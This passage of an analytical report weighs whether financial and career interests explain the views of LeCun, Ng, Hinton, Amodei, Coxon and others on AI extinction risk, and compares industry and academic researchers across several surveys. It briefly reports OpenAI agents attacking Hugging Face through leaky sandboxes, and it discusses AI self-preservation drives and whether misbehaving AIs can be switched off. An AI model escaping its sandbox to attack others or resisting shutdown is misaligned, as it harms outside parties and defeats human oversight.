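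AMI Labs stands to gain from LeCun's reassuring views on extinction, though the benefit is less obvious. Strict rules on advanced AI would presumably cover the start-up too, and it has fewer lawyers than Meta to help it comply. Its investors are also funding progress toward machines that understand the world and make plans, which are close to the machines that concerned researchers fear most.

On the other hand, fear of language models could be very good for AMI Labs. In 2024 LeCun told Swisher that current AI systems are to some extent "intrinsically unsafe" by design, because developers can only train them to behave. He proposed systems that could only pursue a set goal within built-in limits. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed leaky sandboxes, which his competitors could fix without buying anything from him. He could have promoted his company by blaming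 the use of language models to build agents and advising customers to wait for something safer.

### What his exit can and can't settle

The main explanations of LeCun's skepticism made different predictions about what he would say after leaving Meta.

| Explanation | What he should have done after leaving | What he did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta restrained his speech | Sounded more worried within months | Criticized Meta about other things, but voiced no new worry |
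| His interests at Meta biased his belief, and the bias faded when he left | Softened gradually | Showed no sign of it within a year |
| His interests at Meta biased his belief, and habit or his new company kept it in place | Stayed the same | Stayed the same |
| He would have believed it at a university too | Stayed the same | Stayed the same |

The hypothesis that Meta kept LeCun from voicing concern about existential risk seems weak. He could still be lying to protect his reputation, but that would have little to do with his former job, and nobody has produced a private message in which he sounds worried.

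Bias and independent conviction are much harder to separate. Suppose that, before he left, someone gave a 20% chance to restraint, 40% to bias and 40% to a conviction he would have held anywhere. Suppose the chance that he would then go a year without expressing new alarm was 10% if Meta had been restraining him, 85% if he had been biased (since the bias might have faded) and 98% if his conviction was independent of his job. After such a year, restraint would drop to about 3%, while bias would rise to 45% and independent conviction to 52%. These numbers are made up, but any reasonable ones would give a similar result, because he would behave in nearly the same way under either bias or independent conviction.

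Hinton had changed his mind about AI risk before he left Google and wanted to talk about it. LeCun hadn't changed his mind when he left Meta, left over a different dispute, and went straight to another company. These differences weaken the common comparison of their exits, which assumes that Hinton told the truth on leaving and LeCun failed to. A cleaner test of whether corporate roles shaped LeCun's view would require him to give up AMI Labs, sell any shares he has in AI companies and return to NYU full-time. Even then, he might keep the belief because he has argued for it publicly for ten years.

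LeCun's record before 2025 is more useful evidence than his departure from Meta. He had called the danger very unlikely by 2016, when Facebook had little reason to care, and he was willing to contradict Meta about its most expensive project. Both facts make it less likely that his job accounts for most of his skepticism. The best evidence for the critics is that he grew more scornful of the danger while his forecast for human-level AI shortened from decades to about ten years. That could be bias, or it could be the stubbornness of a man who had been right against the majority before and was in the minority again.

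## Ng's ventures and the charge that AI companies profit from fear

LeCun worked for one company for twelve years, so critics can compare his opinions with that company's interests. Ng has usually had several roles at once, and they don't all reward the same opinion about extinction. He also argues that the people warning about extinction have conflicts of interest.

### What Ng has at stake

DeepLearning.AI, one of the ventures SiliconANGLE listed in 2023, sells AI courses and publishes Ng's newsletter, *The Batch*. Landing AI makes software that inspects images for factories and other businesses. The last column of the table is a judgment about the direction of these effects, which nobody has measured.

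| Interest | Dates | If most people came to think existential risk was high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Brain | From 2011 | No obvious effect on Ng now, since he left long ago |
| Coursera | From 2012 | Unclear: fear might put students off AI, but people who think AI is extremely powerful may want to study it |
| Baidu | 2014–17 | Slightly bad for the company, though no major government was then close to restricting AI research over extinction |
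| DeepLearning.AI | From 2017 | Unclear for the same reasons as Coursera, but with more at stake because it teaches only AI |
| Landing AI | From 2017 | Little effect, unless new rules covered ordinary image software |
| AI Fund | From 2018 | Probably bad, because licensing could make models scarcer or more expensive for start-ups |
| Amazon | From 2024 | Unclear: a slowdown would cut demand for its data centers, but rules that favored large companies might help it |

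Only AI Fund gives Ng a fairly clear interest in a low estimate of the risk. Amazon, which he helps to govern, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose leaders are among the people warning about that risk. If those warnings help Anthropic at its competitors' expense, as Ng's theory implies, Amazon profits from them.

Ng has supplied the best evidence about his business interests in education. In an October 2023 letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction. The students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, and he told readers that AI Fund had invested in the company. That December he gave the Senate forum a similar example, of students who avoid AI because they don't want to contribute to extinction, but he didn't mention Kira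 or his stake in it.

Critics seem mostly to imply, rather than state, that these ventures biased Ng. Yampolskiy's argument about developers who benefit from being left alone fits Ng well, but it covers a whole class of people. When Hinton publicly attacked Ng's position in October 2023, he did not mention Ng's companies.

To make the accusation explicit, a critic could start with the policies Ng proposed to the senators. He asked them to put heavier duties on services with many users than on a start-up with 100, and to protect open-source software. Both policies would help the kind of company that AI Fund builds, and AI Fund republished Ng's statement on its website five days after the forum. But Ng also asked for rules on applications of AI, such as medical devices and loan decisions, rather than on the underlying models. Start-ups that build applications would have to follow those rules,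 so this advice might well have cost AI Fund money.

Ng had told the senators that regulating large models made as much sense as regulating high-horsepower motors. In 2024 he used his newsletter to campaign on much the same grounds against SB 1047, the California bill on the largest models. His opposition is consistent with his investments, since start-ups that rely on free models would suffer if developers stopped releasing them. But it is also consistent with his principle that regulation should target applications rather than models, which he had set out before the bill existed.

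### From overpopulation on Mars to science fiction

Ng made his best-known remark about the danger in 2015, when he was at Baidu. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post, quotes it at length (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, he said, people might be dying of pollution there and it would be a pressing issue, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

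He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, applying it to killer robots, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). As that title suggests, he also volunteered that robots would put people out of work, which a company doesn't usually want its chief scientist to tell the public. In a Quora answer republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had landed on Mars yet.

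In the Mars remark, Ng argued only that the threat from AI was too distant to work on, leaving open the possibility that it could one day be serious. By 2023 he was making a stronger claim. In *Existential Risk?*, a newsletter piece written a week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, he said he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". In December he told the senators that he saw no plausible path to extinction, and estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000,000 over the next hundred years.

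Ng, like LeCun, has kept his conclusion while his main reason for it has changed. In 2015 he thought human-level AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Someone relying on that long timeline should have become at least somewhat more worried as AI improved. Ng instead gave new reasons, such as that other AI systems could catch a rogue one. These may be good reasons, and he may have had no cause to consider them in 2015, but people defending a conclusion also tend to find new reasons when the old ones weaken.

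Ng's opinion didn't visibly change when he left Baidu, started several companies and joined a board, but he was moving from one AI business to another, so these moves don't help to separate these explanations. His early remarks show that his skepticism predates AI Fund, his clearest present interest, so the fund can't be its source. They don't settle the question, though, because he was already Baidu's chief scientist and Coursera's chairman when he made them.

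In the original 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng spoke on behalf of "those of us shipping AI technology", who could see no realistic path from their work to such a danger. He was appealing to the knowledge that comes from building AI. The interviewer contrasted him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were worried but didn't build these systems. In 2026, many of the people who are worried do build them. If working on AI made Ng a better judge than Hawking in 2015, it should also give their concerns some weight.

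### Ng's accusation

In the last week of October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies didn't want open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) summarized the interview as an accusation that Big Tech was lying. President Biden signed his executive order on AI that same week, and Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety.

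This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by keeping out competitors. In his Senate statement, Ng described how it would work. Large companies hype up fear, and lawmakers respond by requiring licenses or burdensome reports. Big companies can afford to comply but new ones can't, so the rules "pull up the ladder" and lock in the big companies' market.

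In both the statement and the October letter, Ng also accuses nonprofits of conjuring up "phantoms" so they can raise money to fight them, and individuals of seeking attention that leads to speaker fees. His wording changed slightly between the two. In October he didn't doubt that "many" of the worried people were sincere, but by December this had become "some". He also left out the letter's accusation that legislators attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies when he addressed the Senate.

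Ng's position had hardly changed by September 2026. Constantin reports that Ng told Bloomberg TV the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. The new wave of alarm had begun nine days earlier, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting on that wave found people were imitating one another rather than coordinating.

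### Hinton, LeCun and Hassabis respond

Hinton replied to Ng on X on 31 October 2023: "Andrew Ng is claiming that the idea that AI could make us extinct is ..." Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) printed the post in full.

Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, since he now says he left mainly because of his age. Even if he had left purely to warn people, that would refute only the claim that everyone who warns of extinction is serving a large company, and Ng had already said that many of them were sincere.

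Ng doesn't seem to have answered Hinton directly. In that day's newsletter he wrote that his greatest fear for AI was that overhyped risks would let lobbyists secure rules that "suppress open-source and crush innovation", as VentureBeat reported. He also posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

LeCun did answer Hinton, saying that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. This version of the charge allows that Hinton may be sincere, because an honest warning can still help companies lobby. The situation resembles the tobacco industry's 1954 pamphlet, since a company can spread independent scientists' opinions without paying for them or changing them.

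Two days earlier, in a reply to Max Tegmark quoted by DailyAI, LeCun had said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture. All three had signed the statement on extinction. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that Google DeepMind wasn't trying to capture regulators. He wanted discussions about rules for superintelligent AI to start early and include China. His denial is weak evidence, because an executive would probably make it whether or not it was sincere.

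LeCun also wrote that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used. He attributed the executives' worries to a superiority complex that led them to believe it was fine for them to build such systems but not for everybody else. He was accusing them of biased belief, in the terms used for the skeptics, while Ng's talk of "creating fear" sounds more like an accusation of lying. The two accusations need different evidence, and critics of the AI companies switch between the two as easily as critics of LeCun do.

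### Three ways to profit from fear

Critics also attribute motives other than regulatory capture to AI companies. LeCun suggested one in May 2026, when he advised people not to listen to chief executives because they profit from "propping up the power of the products they sell". He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, and he recommended listening to economists instead, Angelo reported. The same argument could apply to warnings about extinction, since a system that might defeat humanity also sounds capable enough to do ordinary business work.

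In 2023, Meredith Whittaker, the former Google organizer who now runs the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech uses to promote its products and shore up its position, according to Business Insider. She and others say the companies also want to distract people from arguments about copyright and jobs.

The science writer Philip Ball argued more broadly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He thinks the companies have done this so successfully that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. He also complains that the press showed little interest in where Coxon's claims came from and assumed that people who build the technology must know best.

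That is a reasonable complaint about the press. But if the executives now believe the myth, evidence of cynicism would support Ball's account and evidence of sincerity couldn't count against it, so it is hard to say what would show that he is wrong.

### Testing the charge

The charge against AI companies depends on the same premises as the one against LeCun and Ng, except that the interest is in *high* perceived risk. The premises are that the person has such an interest, that interests of this kind bias judgment or speech, and that the person would have said something different without it. The experiments support the second premise equally well whether the interest is in high or low perceived risk. The other two require evidence about the companies.

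Whether an AI company profits from public fear depends on how strongly governments react, which the company can't choose. If a company has 30% of a market, licensing might raise its share to 40% by driving out smaller rivals. But if the rules also shrink the whole market, the company gains only if the market shrinks by less than 25%. Mild rules would make it richer, while a ban on training larger models could cost it far more than the added share was worth.

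Two pieces of evidence from 2023 support the idea that large companies had a motive. In May, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, which is close to what Ng describes. DailyAI also cites a leaked memo in which a Google employee admitted that open-source developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. If others at Google agreed, the company had a good reason to want fewer of these competitors. But the employee recommended working with the open-source community and didn't suggest using fear.

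The reaction to SB 1047 fits the charge less well. Fear of catastrophe was the main argument for the bill, so if the big companies had been stoking fear to get such laws, they should have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after lawmakers had softened it. Ng could reply that companies want rules they have helped to write, such as a federal license, rather than ones that let a state sue them. That's plausible, but the charge would then fit a company whether it supported regulation or opposed it.

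LeCun has also undermined the idea that fear is good advertising. He accuses chief executives of exaggerating AI's power to sell it, yet he has called Amodei's and Altman's warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Both claims could be true if warnings about jobs attract customers and warnings about extinction repel them, or if the executives misjudge what sells. But he can't easily explain the extinction warnings by their sales value if he thinks they have none.

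The best evidence for the charge would be a private document in which an executive called the risk negligible but proposed publicizing it anyway. No such document seems to have surfaced, despite lawsuits, leaks and much hostile reporting about these companies. It would be the counterpart of the memo critics would need to prove that LeCun lied.

### Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog often covers AI risk, wrote one of the fullest replies to the charge. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the same three motives (hype, distraction and regulatory capture) as "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb".

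His evidence on the leaders is good, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligent AI. The transcript is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate on safety.

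Alexander also cites a private exchange reported in the New Yorker. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of a meeting, but if alarm about AI had been a plan to make money, Brockman presumably wouldn't have needed to ask how to raise more.

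Altman also warned about AI before he helped found OpenAI, writing on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In late 2023, when OpenAI was worth tens of billions of dollars, he told an interviewer that he didn't think people would go extinct, so if money explains the change, it made him less worried.

A later interest can't have caused an earlier belief, but it could be why someone kept that belief. This made LeCun's case hard to judge, because he called the danger very unlikely years before Meta had much reason to care. Anyone who thinks Amodei's words in 2013 clear him of self-interest should give LeCun similar credit for his words in 2016. Amodei's case is somewhat stronger because he spoke before he had any job in the industry.

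Selection also explains much of what Alexander describes. Someone who believed in 2013 that AI would become powerful enough to destroy humanity had more reason than most people to start an AI company, because they expected the technology to be extraordinarily powerful. The founders' beliefs would then explain why they own shares in AI companies, rather than the shares explaining the beliefs.

Hinton's case also weakens the argument about outside experts. Alexander says that Hinton quit his job at Google, and soon afterwards says of Hinton and Bengio that neither "was affiliated with a major AI company". Bengio never worked for a technology giant, but Hinton spent ten years at Google. Although he is independent now, he became alarmed while working there, partly because of the company's unreleased systems, so his belief did not form independently of the industry.

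The error matters less than it might seem. Hinton censored himself at Google because he worried that his warnings would harm the company. If fear had been good for business, a loyal vice-president would have had no reason to hold back. His impression doesn't prove that fear was bad for Google, but he was in a better position to judge than most people.

Most of the other outsiders Alexander names used to work inside AI companies. He lists Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI, as well as Coxon. (Kokotajlo and Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about superintelligence.) Companies hired some of these people to work on safety, so they were probably worried before they arrived. Alexander chose them because they had spoken out, and people who leave an AI company without any fear of extinction rarely announce it. The list therefore shows that some people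 stay worried after their interest ends, but it can't support his claim that people inside the companies are "no more likely to raise the alarm" than those who have left. To support that claim, he needs surveys of people who weren't chosen for their opinions. He does cite one, in which most of the researchers were academics.

He also treats LeCun differently. After arguing at length that money doesn't explain the warnings, he mentions in parentheses that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried", clearly hinting that LeCun's financial interest explains his view. If a stake in an AI company doesn't discredit Amodei, the suggestion that it discredits LeCun needs an argument.

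His third claim, that such a plot would be dumb, depends on the size of *x*. In 2023, stoking fear might have been a shrewd plan for a company that expected a mild licensing scheme. The plan looks worse if the public takes the warnings seriously enough to demand that the company stop. This claim is the least useful of the three because companies sometimes follow foolish plans.

### What Coxon gave up

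Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and said this was "not a marketing stunt". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people, and later counts were higher. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

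Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gives the best account of what Coxon's resignation cost him. He left Anthropic after four months, but employees there must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he kept none. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably kept their shares.

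Nobody has published the value of what he gave up. Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars, but that would include shares due to vest over later years if he had stayed. Two more months would have secured only the first part. Still, a man mainly interested in money would have waited those two months and then published the same post.

This makes his warning a fairly good example of a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker if it is believed. He would have lost the Anthropic shares by resigning when he did even if nobody had believed him, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those would presumably fall in value if governments acted on his warning and halted the training of new models.

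According to the hype theory, by contrast, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and raises the value of every AI company, so Coxon's OpenAI shares give him a reason to frighten people. Whether the shares count as evidence for or against his honesty therefore depends on which theory one starts with. Coxon also gained the kind of visibility that Ng had in mind when he mentioned speaker fees.

The money he gave up is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to show he was right. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later, which he could only forecast, like everyone else. He also complained of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among his colleagues, which a company would be unlikely to include in a publicity campaign.

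### What other concerned researchers stand to gain or lose

Most concerned researchers have given up less than Coxon. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks still work for Anthropic, whose employees normally receive shares. Those shares may give them a reason to play down the risk, but they also have a professional reason to emphasize it, because they lead teams that would have much less to do if people agreed with Ng. When Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan, he was probably not trying to raise its share price, but he did make a strong case for his own team's work.

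According to Alexander, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later withdrew the threat to his shares. He now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his current job does depend on people taking the risk seriously.

Two days after news broke that Hinton had left Google, a reporter asked him about his investment in Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. He had no plans to withdraw the money, because language models had many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere, according to Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. The investment probably gives him a financial reason to play down AI's dangers, since strict rules on language models would hurt Cohere, though critics might call it hypocritical.

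The software company ServiceNow bought Bengio's Element AI in 2020, so he may also have made money from the industry. His main interest now is in LawZero, whose donors presumably give because they think advanced AI is dangerous. This gives him an interest in a high estimate of the risk, but he had already been warning about it for two years when he founded LawZero.

Ng's accusation about nonprofits is therefore stronger in one respect than the one about companies, because it is obvious which view of the risk serves a nonprofit's interests. An organization that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its purpose if everyone accepted that the chance of one was 1 in 10,000,000. Its staff have as plain a conflict of interest as a skeptic at Meta. The sums are smaller, and many of the staff could earn more at an AI company, but the experiments found sizable bias with very little money at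 stake. Selection also affects which views the staff hold, since hardly anyone takes such a job without already being worried.

The donors have mixed interests too. Much of the money for AI safety research has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Both were early investors in Anthropic. Someone who has funded research on the danger and owned part of a company that builds the technology could gain from almost any level of public concern, except none or enough to shut the company down.

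Donors don't simply reward whoever is most frightened, either. People in the field have complained that its largest funder avoids several of the field's founding writers, including some of the most pessimistic. A researcher who depends on such grants might be wiser to sound worried but moderate. The funding would then pull estimates toward the middle, a possibility that neither Ng nor his critics usually consider.

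### When self-interest explains everything

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and has probably gained more from the boom than anyone mentioned so far. If talk of extinction sold AI, he should be spreading it, but he told CBS that predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, September 2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called them hurtful a few days later.

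Self-interest could easily explain his calm, because a slowdown in AI would mean fewer chip sales. But if he had raised the alarm, critics could have said he was advertising the power of his chips. Nearly everyone in the dispute could likewise be accused of self-interest whichever position they took.

| Who | Why alarm might pay | Why calm might pay | What they say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Makes his products look powerful and could bring rules that exclude rivals | Avoids rules that could stop his company | Alarm |
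| Huang | Makes AI, and so his chips, look powerful | Avoids a slowdown in chip sales | Calm |
| LeCun, at Meta | Makes Meta's AI look powerful | Protects the release of open-weight models | Calm |
| Ng | Makes AI courses look essential | Keeps students keen and models cheap for start-ups | Calm |
| Hinton | Brings attention and invitations | Protects his investment in Cohere | Alarm |
| Coxon | Brings fame, and might raise OpenAI's value | Protects OpenAI from strict rules | Alarm |

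For each person in the table, a reader can find a selfish reason for what they said, and could have found one if all six had said the opposite. The theory that self-interest explains their views therefore can't predict whether someone will be alarmed or calm, unless its proponents specify in advance which interest should win.

The calculation about market share implies a more precise version of the charge. Promoting fear of AI should appeal most to companies that sell access to closed models and expect mild rules to weaken their rivals, and least to chipmakers, start-ups and companies that give their models away. That version fits the warnings from Amodei and Hassabis and the skepticism of Huang, Ng and LeCun. It even fits Meta's AI chief, who warned about superintelligence in November 2026, after the company had become less open with its models.

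But these cases suggested the rule, so they can't also test it. Microsoft is a fairer test, since it was OpenAI's largest backer in 2023 and by that rule should have favored alarm, yet two of its top executives disagreed. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said in June 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had signed the sentence on extinction a few days or weeks earlier.

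The rule can at least be tested. It predicts that LeCun will begin to see some merit in licensing if AMI Labs succeeds and starts selling access to closed models that others can't match, and that Amodei would become less alarmed about AI if Anthropic began to give its models away. Critics who are confident that money explains these men's opinions could write down such forecasts now, with dates.

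## Whether industry researchers worry less than academics

If corporate employment lowers concern about existential risk, it should affect many people besides LeCun and Ng, and industry researchers should report less concern on average than academics. Surveys can test this without anyone choosing which well-known researchers to count, which was the problem with Scott Alexander's list of worried outsiders.

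Surveys also avoid some of the pressure researchers face when they speak publicly. Jacob Coxon said in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express fear. They have much less reason to do this in an anonymous questionnaire. A gap between industry and academic researchers in such a survey would therefore point more to biased belief or selection than to researchers holding back their views.

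### The same 5% in both sectors

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 each. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the median for each outcome, meaning the middle answer when all the answers are lined up in order. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.)

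| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Respondents in both sectors again gave a median answer of 5% when asked directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...".

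Industry researchers were somewhat more hopeful about AI, but no less worried about catastrophe. Critics accuse LeCun and Ng of dismissing the danger, so the extra hope does little to support the critics' case, whether it comes from bias or selection.

However, a median can stay the same even when some people's answers change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the whole sample, about 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If another 7 in every 100 respondents had answered zero instead of 5%, the median would still have been 5%. Corporate jobs could therefore have reassured a noticeable minority of industry researchers even though the medians are equal.

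The median probability respondents gave for extinction did differ between other groups. It was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. It was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, published in 2026, describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but doesn't compare industry with academia. Opinion may have changed a good deal since the 2023 comparison. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them more optimistic than progress at the current speed or faster would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which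 more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller than these figures suggest.

### Who paid for the survey, and how it asked

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety work, paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey's framing of the extinction question and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

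Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format, about as large as the gap between Hinton's 10% and Ng's 1 in 10,000,000. Estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat 5% as a precise measure of what they believe.

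Question wording that inflated everyone's answers would be a bigger problem for estimating how dangerous AI is than for comparing industry researchers with academics. Both groups answered the same questions, so the inflation would mostly cancel out of the comparison. It would distort the gap only if the wording affected the two groups differently.

### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities, which they think treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. They surveyed people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organizations.

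The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into up to three categories each. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

The researchers compared industry with academia because they expected people with different incentives to have different worries. But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share worried about existential risk was about the same in both.

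The UCL result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Those respondents estimated how likely a disaster is, while the UCL respondents said which problem they put first. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening, and she would be in the majority in both surveys.

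The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together, the four categories make up at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use.

The UCL question can reasonably test whether a job changes what someone pays attention to, but it is a poor test of whether the job lowers their estimate of the risk. When Ng compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, he was mostly saying that it didn't deserve attention yet. If working for a company encouraged that attitude, industry researchers should have been less likely than academics to name existential risk.

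However, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. If the written answers split between sectors in the same way as the whole sample, about 860 came from industry and government together. If the true share were 3.4% in every sector, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.4 percentage points. So the true share outside universities could be 2%, and the team might not have detected the difference.

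The response rate was also low. The team emailed 99,516 people and analyzed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. The 7.6% rate it reports counts everyone who started the survey.

The UCL team calls existential risk speculative and argues that AI safety research gives it too much priority. AI Impacts' funders tend toward the opposite view, so it is mildly reassuring that neither team found industry researchers less worried than academics.

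### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about skepticism more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He found most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship program.

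Field drew nine statements from Yampolskiy's catalog of objections and from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again. The averages below are from the first ratings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

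| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
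| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think it will have no goals of its own, someone can always switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. LeCun and Hinton disagree in much the same way.

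The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Hinton's point that almost any large goal gives a system reason to stay switched on. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. But people who are already worried probably read more about the danger, so the link between knowledge and concern doesn't show that learning about the danger makes people worry.

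On the statement closest to the critics' claim, that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry averaged 0.30 higher than academia. Whether a gap of that size means anything depends on how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which for two groups of sizes *n₁* and *n₂* is

s × √(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers, here 1.19. Field's percentages would give about 18 people in industry and 74 in academia if all 111 had stated their occupation. The standard error would then be 1.19 × √(1/18 + 1/74), or about 0.31, so the gap is no bigger than one would expect from chance.

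The groups were probably smaller than that. Eighteen whole-number ratings cannot average 3.57, but 14 can, and Field's averages and percentages both fit about 14 people in industry and 55 in academia. Groups of that size raise the standard error to 0.36, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 in the opposite direction to 1.0 in the observed direction. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.30 would take about 250 people in each group.

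The 1.70 gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to be due to chance, even with only about 7 safety researchers, and selection is the obvious explanation.

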